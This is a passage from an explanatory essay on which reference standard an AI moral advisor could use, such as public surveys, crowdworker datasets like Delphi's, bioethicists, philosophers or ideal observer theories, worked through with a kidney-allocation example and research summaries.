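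Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between matchings that gave kidneys to the same, maximum number of patients. In five-year simulations, the exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. With them, it matched patients with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Most of the effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same results, so two populations that rank patients alike but disagree about the size of the gaps between them would produce similar matches. But an advisor that tells the surgeon she has penalised drinking by six years too many needs to know the size of the gaps as well as the ranking.

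Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using the scores in a real exchange. The MTurk participants may not represent the general population, and they lacked facts such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The researchers would want input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, but they don't know what mix would be best.

Existing hospital criteria also come from particular people. According to Freedman and colleagues, a committee often sets the weights in an exchange, in an opaque and ad hoc way. Since most exchanges, unlike many members of the public, ignore misbehaviour that caused the disease, a surgeon who penalises drinking before diagnosis could look biased by the exchanges' criteria and ordinary by the public's. (Drinking after diagnosis is different, because it disqualifies patients from the waiting list.)

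### The Moral Machine's three clusters

The best-known comparison of populations, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), analysed about 40 million decisions from an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Players saw 13 dilemmas per session, which varied nine factors, including the number of people on each side, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared. Across all players, that chance was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones.

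The researchers then standardised the nine estimates for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players and grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

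The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and for fit people. The preference for pedestrians who crossed legally was similar in all three clusters.

If these differences carried over to decisions about kidneys, which a game about cars can't show, a surgeon who gave a lot of weight to youth might seem harsh towards older patients in Japan and unremarkable in Colombia. Standardised results can also exaggerate disagreement, because they measure each country's preference against the average. Players in two clusters could differ a lot on this scale and still mostly spare the same person.

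The sample is large but not representative, because people chose to play. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. They also don't think that policy should simply follow public opinion. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with participants' strong preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues conclude that a government that adopts such a rule will have to explain it and should expect a backlash when a car kills children. So even someone who agrees with the commission has a reason to find out what the public thinks.

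### From Scruples to Delphi

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes posted between November 2018 and April 2019 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly towards someone, usually in a private quarrel. It also contains 626,714 judgments of these anecdotes by forum members, and 10,000 simpler dilemmas, each a choice between two actions. Even if the members are good judges of private quarrels, that is little evidence of how they would allocate kidneys.

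The dilemmas became part of the training data for Delphi, an AI system that responds to a short description of an action with a moral judgment. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments compiled from several datasets. Delphi could adjust to context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. The public demonstration opened in October 2021, and people soon posted examples of its mistakes. The researchers then updated the system to prevent racist and sexist outputs and stated more clearly that Delphi was only a research demonstration.

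The preprint reports that Delphi predicted "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time on cases it hadn't seen. The published version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), gives the same figure as the rate at which Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels. It describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, most of them educated and white. This description is more accurate and makes the system's failures easier to understand. For example, Delphi judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, although many people there find it offensive.

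Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. Delphi could only agree, disagree or stay neutral, so the researchers rewrote each item in several ways and counted its answers. Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and less to community and loyalty, roughly as expected of young Americans. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the groups who supplied its labels. US workers on MTurk tend to be younger and better educated than the population and to have lower incomes, and a smaller share of them are non-white.

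This population is a problem for an advisor because nobody had a good reason to choose it. Crowdworkers have no special knowledge of ethics, and they don't represent the people an advisor's verdicts would affect. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, add that the workers have no control over how a model later uses their judgments. Delphi's creators said it was not meant to give people moral advice. But Talat and colleagues argue that a system that outputs moral judgments can't be merely descriptive, because moral judgments are claims about how things ought to be.

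### Sampling, weighting and aggregation rules

Once someone has picked a population, they still have to decide how to combine its judgments. Suppose 40% of adults under 40 would penalise past drinking, compared with 65% of older adults. In an online sample where 70% of people are under 40, 47.5% would favour a penalty. If only 40% of the country's adults are under 40, weighting the answers to match raises that figure to 55%, which turns a majority against the penalty into a majority for it.

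Weighting can correct only for features that researchers record, so it won't help if, for instance, people who answer surveys about kidneys care unusually much about personal responsibility. Researchers must also decide whom the weighted total should represent. In the Moral Machine cluster analysis, the number of players per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Counting every player equally gives the largest country more than 4,000 times the influence of the smallest, while counting every country equally gives a player in the smallest more than 4,000 times the influence of a player in the largest. Weighting by population would avoid both results, but it would rely heavily on those 101 people to represent their whole country.

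The aggregation rule can also change the verdict. Suppose five people consider patient B, the heavy drinker who would gain six more years of life than A. Three would deduct seven years for the drinking, and two would deduct none.

| Rule | Result | Patient chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes for A, 2 for B | A |
| Average penalty | (7 + 7 + 7 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 4.2 years | B |
| Median penalty | 7 years | A |

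The average takes account of how far apart people are, which is useful if their scores are honest estimates with independent errors. But people can shift it by exaggerating. If one of the three claimed to want a penalty of 40 years, the average would rise to 10.8 and the group would choose A. A majority vote is harder to manipulate by exaggeration and gives each person an equal say, so it suits a group that has a right to decide. When used as evidence, however, it can amplify a shared bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would combine models of individuals into models of groups, but they leave open which rule is best.

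Pooled Bradley–Terry scores are easy to misread. In the kidney study, the most popular patient scored 1 and the runner-up 0.236. As Freedman and colleagues explain, this means that participants would very rarely choose the runner-up over the first, not that saving the first is more than four times as important. If everyone preferred young patients only slightly, the scores would still differ enormously.

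The ranking of patients also depends on the form of the model. Freedman and colleagues fitted the scores in two ways. When they gave each patient a separate score, the 30-year-old with cancer in remission scored higher than the 30-year-old heavy drinker, 0.24 to 0.10. When they built the scores from the three features, the order was reversed in the published figures, 0.13 to 0.29. The participants' choices agree with the first order, and the researchers used the first set of scores in their simulations. An advisor that relied on the second set would have told the surgeon that the public counts cancer against a patient more than drinking, although the public's answers suggest the opposite.

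### What a single label hides

Researchers who train or test AI systems often reduce many people's judgments to one label per case. Suppose 95% of a group choose patient B over patient A in one case, and 53% choose B in another, which was the split on the most contested kidney pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study. Both cases get the label "B". If the surgeon chooses A in both, an advisor that has only the labels will treat the two disagreements alike, even though she is almost alone in the first case and nearly half the group agrees with her in the second.

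If Snoswell and colleagues (2026) are right that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, single labels will often suggest more agreement than there is. Delphi's answers have this problem. When Davies tried it for Nautilus, it called capital punishment "discretionary", which could mean that people disagree about the death penalty or that they agree it is up to each state. Talat and colleagues object to the claim that diverse annotators are an advantage for such a system. Conflicting judgments are useful in a description of what people think, but a system that has to give one verdict can't follow them all.

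*Scruples* keeps the distribution of judgments for each anecdote, which is better, but the median anecdote has only eight judgments. If a community were evenly divided, eight independent judgments would split 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time, so a lopsided result from so few people is weak evidence of consensus.

The distribution may still not show who disagrees. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose A and 30 choose B. If the 30 include all ten dialysis patients in the sample, the surgeon has reason to find out what those patients know. If patients have a special right to a say, their agreement matters for that reason too. An advisor can notice this only if it keeps each person's answers with some information about that person. Keswani and colleagues found that individual answers also allow better predictions. Repeated answers from the same people would show whether a 53–47 split reflects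 two settled camps or many people who keep changing their minds.

### Popularity and correctness

The case for a public standard is strongest when the facts are known and people disagree about priorities. No medical test can determine how many expected years of life a history of drinking should offset. If the public owns the hospitals and supplies the kidneys, it seems fairer for the public to decide than whichever surgeon is on call. Patients would also get the same treatment regardless of who was on call.

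Talat and colleagues object that a moral judgment isn't correct just because it is the average one. They contrast ethics with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close, since nobody can check a moral average the way one can check a guess by weighing the ox. They also point out that in some parts of Europe a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, which a system trained on local opinion could learn. Moral views change through argument, but critics of a model of present opinion have nobody to argue with, a problem Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

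This is a strong objection to using popularity as evidence. It is a weaker objection to a public's right to set priorities, since elections don't guarantee correct answers either, but it still shows that people need a way to challenge the result. They could challenge the kidney scores, because a hospital could publish the eight numbers and the public could debate them. A judgment that a neural network extracted from 1.7 million examples would be much harder to challenge.

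Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would correct the public's answers as they would the surgeon's, by predicting informed and impartial judgments. They call this "artificial improved democracy". Suppose 55% of the public would penalise past drinking, many because they believe former drinkers usually lose a transplanted kidney. If that belief is false, and only 40% would still want a penalty after learning this, the corrected standard has no penalty.

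The corrected figure is better evidence, but it is less clear whether it respects people's right to a say, because the informed majority is only predicted and nobody has actually changed their mind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that basing public policy on such predictions would be controversial. Where there is time, it would be better to give a representative group the facts and ask again. A hospital could do this every few years, well before an urgent case arises.

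If the public says that wealth shouldn't count but its choices favour rich patients, researchers can also correct those choices by removing the effect of wealth, and can cite the public's own view as justification. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with an outside standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They checked whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for 213 kinds of people. It failed to do so in 1.3% of cases overall, and in about 6% of cases for groups defined by economic status, such as poor or homeless people. Extra training on judgments about social justice and other neglected topics reduced the overall rate to 0.7%. When the statements said that people *should* have each right, the original system failed in only 0.2% of cases, so some of its failures may have reflected how the world is rather than how the crowdworkers thought it ought to be.

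A survey can't supply this correction when people openly endorse the bias. If most residents of a region thought that Roma patients should wait longer, ethnicity would not appear on their list of excluded features, and an advisor that used the list would not correct a surgeon who agreed. A wider population might exclude ethnicity, but Roma patients' protection would then depend on how widely the researchers had sampled. Although the public can reasonably claim a right to decide how much drinking should count, it has no comparable right to decide that some citizens matter less, so the rule against doing so has to come from something other than the survey.

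## Which experts should count, and for what

A hospital that doesn't trust a survey to protect minorities could turn to experts. But someone can be an expert on one part of a moral question and no better than anyone else on the rest. In the surgeon's case, the parts include facts, such as how long each patient would live with the kidney; arguments, such as what a rule about years of life implies for patients over 70; whether the procedure gives every patient a fair hearing; and the verdict on whether A or B should get the kidney.

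| Group | What its members can most plausibly claim to know | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Facts about survival, organ rejection and life on dialysis | Compare forecasts with what happens |
| Moral philosophers | Which conclusions follow from which principles | Go through the reasoning |
| Ethics committees | How to hear everyone involved and treat like cases alike | Review the committee's records |
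| Religious authorities | What a tradition teaches about a case | Consult its texts and other scholars |

Members of all four groups also give verdicts, and there is no agreed way to check those. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) reproduces a column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* as the Ethicist, separated his verdict from a question an expert could check. A reader's mother and stepfather planned to leave nothing to any child whose spouse didn't meet their religious standards. Appiah consulted a scholar of Judaism, who confirmed that in mainstream Jewish law even people who abandon the faith can inherit. That largely settled whether the plan followed Jewish law. It didn't settle whether the plan was wise or decent, and Appiah gave his own argument that it was neither.

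Authority over moral verdicts has passed from one group of experts to another before. Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, recall that for a long time doctors did medical ethics for other doctors. In the second half of the twentieth century, critics exposed the profession's blind spots about the rights of patients, women, minorities and people with disabilities, and academically trained bioethicists became a new authority. The doctors had shared a bias despite their knowledge of the facts.

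### The credentials problem

A hospital can choose forecasters by their track records, but it can't choose moral experts this way because moral verdicts have no ground truth. Philosophers call the difficulty of identifying moral experts the *credentials problem*. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) cites the philosopher Michael Cholbi's point that even if one group held true moral beliefs more often than others, nobody would have a generally reliable way to identify that group. That leaves us to judge people by their training, the quality of their reasoning, and how far they agree with us.

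Someone with a doctorate in ethics knows the main theories but may not know which of them is true, since people with the same doctorate disagree widely about that.

Reasoning is easier to examine. If a colleague argues that patient B should get the kidney because B would gain more years of life, the surgeon can see whether the conclusion follows. But another colleague can argue just as carefully for patient A from the premise that the kidney should go to whoever has waited longest.

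Agreement also matters in choosing experts. Most people would reject a moral adviser who thought slavery was acceptable for that reason alone. But if the surgeon listens only to people who share her views on kidneys, her experts will never correct those views. She could compromise by testing candidates on settled questions and then trusting those who do well on disputed ones. This assumes that people who do well on easy moral questions also do better on hard ones, which may be true but is hard to check.

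How serious the problem is depends on what moral expertise consists of. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) describes two accounts. For Peter Singer, a moral expert gathers information, judges what is relevant, combines it with a basic moral position and eliminates bias. Such an expert can at least explain her reasoning. For John McDowell, the experts are virtuous people who see what matters in a situation, and no set of rules captures what they know. A nurse might sense that a quiet patient is frightened rather than indifferent, without being able to explain how. If McDowell is right, people may need some moral expertise themselves to recognise it in others.

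It is easier to show that someone lacks expertise than that they have it, because their verdicts can't all be right if they change with something irrelevant. Researchers have tested whether philosophers' verdicts change in this way.

### Order and framing effects in philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some were versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone can save five people by turning a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a person in front of the trolley. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just considered the push. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups', both in these scenarios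 and in ones about omissions and moral luck. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

An order effect sets a minimum for a group's error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers assign the order at random, and that 70% of philosophers accept a principle after one order and 50% after the other. At least 20% of them would then answer differently depending on the order. If the principle is either right or wrong, each of these people is wrong after one of the two orders, so the group is wrong at least 10% of the time on average across the two orders. This doesn't show whether philosophers are more reliable than other people, because two groups can be equally sensitive to order while one is right more often.

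In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a test of framing, based on a well-known problem about a deadly disease. Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, but people choose differently depending on which description they read. Philosophers were swayed by the wording no less than other academics. The effects were no smaller when participants had to wait and think about other ways of describing the case. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

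Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, tested whether moral judgments depend on who is acting. They used Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Some participants judged what Jim was obliged to do, and others judged what they would be obliged to do in his place. Who was acting affected the judgments of both students and philosophers, but in opposite directions. If that result holds up, philosophical training may replace one bias with another.

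Defenders of philosophers reply that such cases are artificial, and that a philosopher who judges trolley cases badly may still judge well whether a patient with dementia can refuse dialysis. That may be so, but philosophers themselves treat verdicts on artificial cases as evidence for their theories, and the trolley problem is among the cases they know best.

A stronger reply is that philosophers' expertise lies in reasoning over time. They write drafts, answer objections and revise, so a view that someone has defended for years may not depend on which case she read first. A pause during a questionnaire hardly tests this, and researchers could not easily randomize the order in which philosophers meet ideas over a whole career. However, the earlier example of philosophers from Oxford and Harvard suggests that starting points can have lasting effects.

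Order effects on judgments of individual cases might be defensible, since judging one case can teach a person something about the next. This might excuse a philosopher who judges turning the trolley differently after considering the push. But the principles people endorse at the end of the experiment shouldn't depend on the order, because by then everyone has read the same cases.

The studies are most relevant to an advisor that uses experts' quick verdicts as its reference standard. If it asks philosophers or transplant physicians to judge hundreds of kidney cases, it should vary the order and wording of the cases, as it would for the surgeon.

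### Experts on what theories imply

Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers can help people form moral beliefs even if philosophers are no better than anyone else at finding the true ones. In his terms, *strong* moral experts know the correct moral position and draw the right conclusions from it. *Weak* moral experts know a range of positions that might be correct and can work out what each one implies. He thinks philosophers are weak experts and should explain what each theory implies, so that members of the public can compare the theories and their implications and decide which to accept.

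Suppose the surgeon believes that a kidney should go where it adds the most years of life, and also that older patients should have the same chance of a kidney as younger ones. A philosopher can show her that the first belief would usually put a healthy 30-year-old ahead of an otherwise similar 60-year-old, so she has to restrict or give up one of these beliefs. The philosopher can also explain the drawbacks of the alternatives. For example, if she dislikes the years-of-life rule because it can pass over someone who has waited nine years, the philosopher can point out that a lottery can do the same.

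Some evidence suggests that philosophers have the skills this requires. Mintz-Woo cites work by Prinzing and Vazquez, who found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning. In an earlier literature review, they couldn't tell whether philosophy improves people's reasoning or attracts people who already reason well, but Mintz-Woo points out that his argument works either way. He also thinks that order and framing effects distort philosophers' substantive judgments more than their ability to check an inference. This seems like a correct reading of the experiments, which tested people's verdicts and principles rather than their ability to judge whether an argument was valid.

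The weaker claim is therefore much easier to defend, but it is less useful to an advisor. A weak expert can tell the surgeon that her principles favour B, or that two of them conflict, but not which principle to drop. He would also find nothing wrong with the consistent racist's inferences. Mintz-Woo himself says that psychologists are better suited to teach people about heuristics and biases.

Weak expertise isn't entirely neutral, because someone has to decide which theories deserve attention. Mintz-Woo would draw mainly on positions that contemporary philosophers take seriously, and he concedes that someone whose values no philosopher has considered will get less help. He suggests that a philosopher writing in a newspaper can argue for one position if others are likely to respond, but that a bioethicist advising a patient one-on-one should be able to work with many. An AI advisor helping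 the surgeon at 3 a.m. is also advising one-on-one, so by the same reasoning it should explain what several positions imply, not just the one it favours.

### When bioethicists and the public disagree

Hospitals and governments often want more than implications, so they ask bioethicists what to do. For *Bioethicists Today* (2024), Pierson and colleagues surveyed 824 US bioethicists and found that their general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues. The bioethicists were less likely than the public to think abortion is impermissible, but more likely to think paying organ donors is. According to Metselaar and colleagues, the survey also found that bioethicists' views differed from clinicians' and that the field was much less diverse than the population.

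The choice of standard could change what an advisor reports about payment for organs. A doctor who thinks a living donor should be able to sell a kidney might seem mistaken by the bioethicists' standard but fairly ordinary by the public's.

Metselaar and colleagues find it unsurprising that people who spend years studying ethical issues come to different views from people who discuss them occasionally. If the study of ethics works, one would hope for some difference. But the gap could also come from who enters the field or which views colleagues find respectable. Comparing bioethicists with members of the public who have similar backgrounds, and following students through their training, would help separate these explanations. If the students' views already differed from the public's when training began, training didn't cause that difference. If their views changed later, researchers would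 still have to find out whether the change came from better arguments or from adopting their teachers' opinions.

Pierson and colleagues worry that bioethicists are out of touch, and want them to share their views more openly with the public and to diversify the field. Metselaar and colleagues go further and want clinicians, patients and other citizens to take part in the research itself. Otherwise, they warn, academics may moralise about habits they don't understand or turn some public opinions into taboos. But they don't think ethicists should simply represent public opinion, because that would leave ethics research with nothing to discover. In the kidney example, their approach might mean that dialysis patients help interpret the survey on past drinking, and challenge the bioethicists' reading of it, before anyone turns the results into advice.

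### Algorithms that learn from ethicists

Developers can train a system on experts' verdicts for use when no expert is available. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes an early example, MedEthEx. A medical ethicist considered scenarios such as a patient who refuses treatment. She rated the intensity of four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) for each possible response, and said which response was right overall. The program then searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Somebody therefore has to choose the ethicist, which makes the credentials problem a practical one.

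Meier and colleagues (2022) replaced the single trainer with verdicts on clinical cases. Their Medical Ethics Advisor, or METHAD, advises on whether a treatment should go ahead. Its inputs are features of the case that bear on the patient's good, possible harm and the patient's autonomy. It processes them with a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network in which each item has a value that raises or lowers the values of other items according to the weights on the links between them. During training, a learning procedure adjusts the weights until the network's recommendations come close to the verdicts on the training cases. METHAD then outputs a recommendation with a degree of confidence, along with the weights behind it.

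A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a treatment has an expected benefit of 0.6 and an expected harm of 0.2, and the patient's reluctance is 1, on scales from 0 to 1. If the weights are +3, −2 and −2.5, the total is

3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 − 2.5 × 1 = −1.1

A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total), converts this total to 0.25 on a scale where anything above 0.5 favours treatment. If the weight on benefit were +6, the total would be 0.7 and the output 0.67, so the same facts would lead to the opposite recommendation.

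METHAD could not choose between patients A and B. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) report in *Automating Justice* that Meier and colleagues left the principle of justice out of METHAD because including it might have required unwarranted political and economic assumptions. Rahimzadeh and colleagues object that such considerations affect clinical decisions anyway, and that the data should include the values of patients, families and communities. Choosing between two people who need the same kidney is largely a question of justice, so for the surgeon this is the most important omission.

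Meier and colleagues called their first performance results promising, but they measured performance as agreement with human verdicts, and high agreement is compatible with a wide range of accuracy. Suppose a system agrees with committees in 90% of cases, each case has one right answer, and the committees find it 80% of the time. The system is right 90% of the time if all the disagreements are cases the committees got wrong, but only 70% of the time if they are all cases the committees got right. Comparing the system's answers with the committees' verdicts cannot show which of these is true.

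The objection from Demaree-Cotton and colleagues that such a system can at best emulate committees is slightly too strong if taken literally. Like Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists, a model of a committee might do a little better than the people it learned from, by avoiding the mistakes they make when tired. But it can't learn from the verdicts alone that the committee's usual policy is wrong, and pooling verdicts from many committees wouldn't help if they all had the same policy.

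Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' doubt about hard cases is more difficult to answer. They say the training data that Meier and colleagues cite consist of rather obvious decisions. Few people would deny an unconscious adult a painful emergency operation that will probably save his life. It is much harder to say whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, a question that arose in the case of the British baby Charlie Gard.

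This doubt has a mathematical basis. Suppose that in every training case about kidneys, the patient the committee chose had waited longer and would gain more years of life than the alternative. Any positive weights on waiting time and years gained would then reproduce every verdict. But when A has waited nine years longer and B would gain six more years of life, some of those weights favour A and others favour B. The system could therefore match the committee perfectly in training and still have learned nothing about the choice the surgeon faces.

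In some hard cases there may be no single right answer. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that Meier and colleagues could then use their tool to show which weights lead to which decision. In the example above, the decision is to treat if the weight on benefit is more than about 4.8. Two committee members who disagreed about the treatment would at least know why. Used this way, the system needs only the kind of expertise that Mintz-Woo attributes to philosophers.

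They also suggest training a system on large numbers of ordinary people's judgments about simple cases. Meier and colleagues had rejected public surveys because real clinical cases contain too much detail. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues answer that a system could learn from many short cases how people respond to harms, intentions, autonomy and fairness, and then combine these responses in a long case. A person reading the same long case may give too much weight to whichever aspect she is thinking about at the moment. They would first check that the judgments don't depend on framing, and they mention collective reflective equilibrium as a fuller version of the idea. Training on public judgments could produce advice that committees couldn't work out for themselves, but it would replace the experts' standard with one drawn largely from the public.

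### Chatbots and the Ethicist

General-purpose chatbots learn from far more text than any committee produces, and several studies have compared their advice with a professional's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, including one from a man who had hidden from his spouse a trust fund that paid $25,000 a month. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, answered each dilemma after receiving one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. One member of the panel gave no answers. The raters didn't know who had written each answer.

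Some raters scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's answers scored an estimated 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 higher. Other raters saw both answers and picked GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. Only the online participants clearly preferred GPT-4's answers, picking them about 60% of the time. The experts picked them in 55.5% of 110 choices, but there were only 11 experts. Converted to percentages, the confidence interval for the experts runs from about 34% to 75%. They could substantially prefer either source, so this is weak evidence that experts think the two are equally good.

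In a second experiment, 642 people recruited online considered the same dilemmas. When they chose between a human expert and an AI without reading any advice, they picked the AI in 27.4% of cases. Participants who read both answers labelled by source preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases, and those who read them without labels preferred it in 53.7%. Part of the increase from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question, since people who had read the answers said which was more useful rather than whose advice they wanted. The question was the same for labelled and unlabelled answers, so that comparison shows that the label alone made people less favourable to the AI's answers.

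Dillion and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat better result for a later model, GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the Ethicist and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training period partly overlapped with the publication of those columns, so the model may have seen some of them. They avoided this in their own study by choosing dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. In *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) found a similar preference among 404 people, using questions from ten advice columns.

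In all of these studies the reference standard is the raters' opinion. Terwiesch and Meincke write that most ethical dilemmas have no unique best solution, so they measured how useful the advice would seem to the person facing the dilemma. The people who had written to the newspaper were anonymous, so raters imagined being in their place. This is a reasonable way to study whether people will want a chatbot's advice. But a dilemma with several acceptable answers can still have bad ones, and the person asking isn't the only one with a stake. For example, the man's spouse didn't rate the advice about the trust fund, and if surgeons rated advice about kidneys, neither patient would have a say.

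Good writing can also raise a rating without improving the recommendation. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students without knowing the source. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style. Meincke and colleagues tried to match Appiah's style, but they acknowledge that their raters judged the substance and the writing together. If both answers told the man to reveal the trust fund, a preference for one would not show that its recommendation was better.

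Persuasive advice can be wrong. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT gave advice both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. The advice affected people's judgments even though at most one of the two positions can be correct.

Terwiesch told Penn Today that Appiah attributes the Wharton result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If Appiah is right, raters from the same culture may be rating the chatbot highly because it agrees with them. For example, if most raters favour giving an available kidney to a parent, they will probably find an answer that does the same wiser, whether or not dependents should count.

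A better test would assess separately the qualities that these ratings combine. Researchers could rewrite both answers in the same plain style, ask clinicians to check the facts and philosophers to check the inferences, and ask the people affected what each answer had overlooked. An answer that misreported a survival rate or ignored the other patient would lose marks however well it read. If two answers passed all these checks and still disagreed about who should get the kidney, any preference the experts had between them would be a verdict, and the credentials problem would apply again.

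## Principles and ideal observers as the standard

A survey can reflect a population's prejudices, and experts can't prove their verdicts, so an advisor might use a standard that isn't any group's opinion. The simplest such standard is a fixed principle, such as giving a donated kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life. Anyone can read the principle in advance, and it stays the same when a surgeon is tired or public opinion shifts.

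### Three principles and one pair of patients

Suppose doctors have the following information about patients A and B (the numbers are invented).

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life with the kidney | 13 | 20 |
| Expected years of life without it | 5 | 6 |
| Years of life gained | 8 | 14 |
| Chance of dying within a year without it | 20% | 10% |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 2 |

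A rule that maximises years gained selects B. A rule that puts the most urgent patient first selects A, as does one that favours the longest wait. If the surgeon chooses A, an advisor applying one of these rules will report a mistake only if it applies the first.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem with programming principles into a computer is that moral theorists want different principles, and it is hard to justify one set over another. Some principles are also hard to apply. Consequentialists think people should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone in the long run, so applying their principle would require forecasts for everyone the transplant might affect, not just A and B. Absolute rules are simpler, but most people would reject some of the results. Kant, for example, seems to have thought it wrong to lie even to save a friend from an assassin. W.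 D. Ross listed seven basic duties, including justice and beneficence, and allowed one duty to override another. His view is more plausible, but the list gives no way to tell which duty should override the other when they conflict, as they do here.

### Firth's ideal observer

In an ideal observer theory, the standard is how an observer with specified traits would react, rather than a principle. Roderick Firth published the best-known version in 1952. Giubilini and Savulescu list the six traits of his observer.

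| Trait | Meaning | An error it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows all non-moral facts | Relying on a wrong survival forecast |
| Omnipercipient | Can imagine and use all those facts at once | Forgetting B's chart while reading A's |
| Disinterested | Has no interests tied to particular individuals | Favouring a friend |
| Dispassionate | Has no emotions directed at particular individuals | Punishing a patient who was once rude |
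| Consistent | Always reacts in the same way to the same case | Choosing A on Monday and B on Thursday |
| Otherwise normal | Resembles an ordinary person in other respects | None |

Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, not just the morally relevant ones. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that a criterion of moral relevance would have assumed part of what the theory was supposed to define. An AI advisor needs such a criterion because it has to select which facts to look up.

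The traits Firth gives his ideal observer don't remove every bias. If the surgeon favours A because A is her friend, she isn't disinterested. But an observer could like talkative people in general and still be disinterested and dispassionate in Firth's sense, because the liking isn't directed at a particular person. If most people share it, it may even count as normal. Full information would remove the liking if it depended on a false belief, such as that quiet patients skip their medication, but perhaps not if the observer simply found talkative people more appealing.

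### Rawls's competent judges

A year before Firth's paper, John Rawls described judges who could exist. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), a competent judge needs only normal intelligence and the general knowledge expected of an average person, along with the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides and trying to allow for one's own biases, and must be able to imagine what each interest at stake means to the person who has it.

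Rawls doesn't define competence by a judge's verdicts or principles. He wants to test principles against what competent judges decide, and the test would be circular if he picked the judges for holding those principles. He also refuses to define competence by race or class, a practice he considers a mark of ideology.

Even a competent judge's verdict counts as a "considered judgment" only if it meets seven conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear and nothing to gain from the decision. The case must be real, and preferably familiar and not too difficult. The judge must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, must feel certain, and must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. Competent judges must also largely agree on similar cases.

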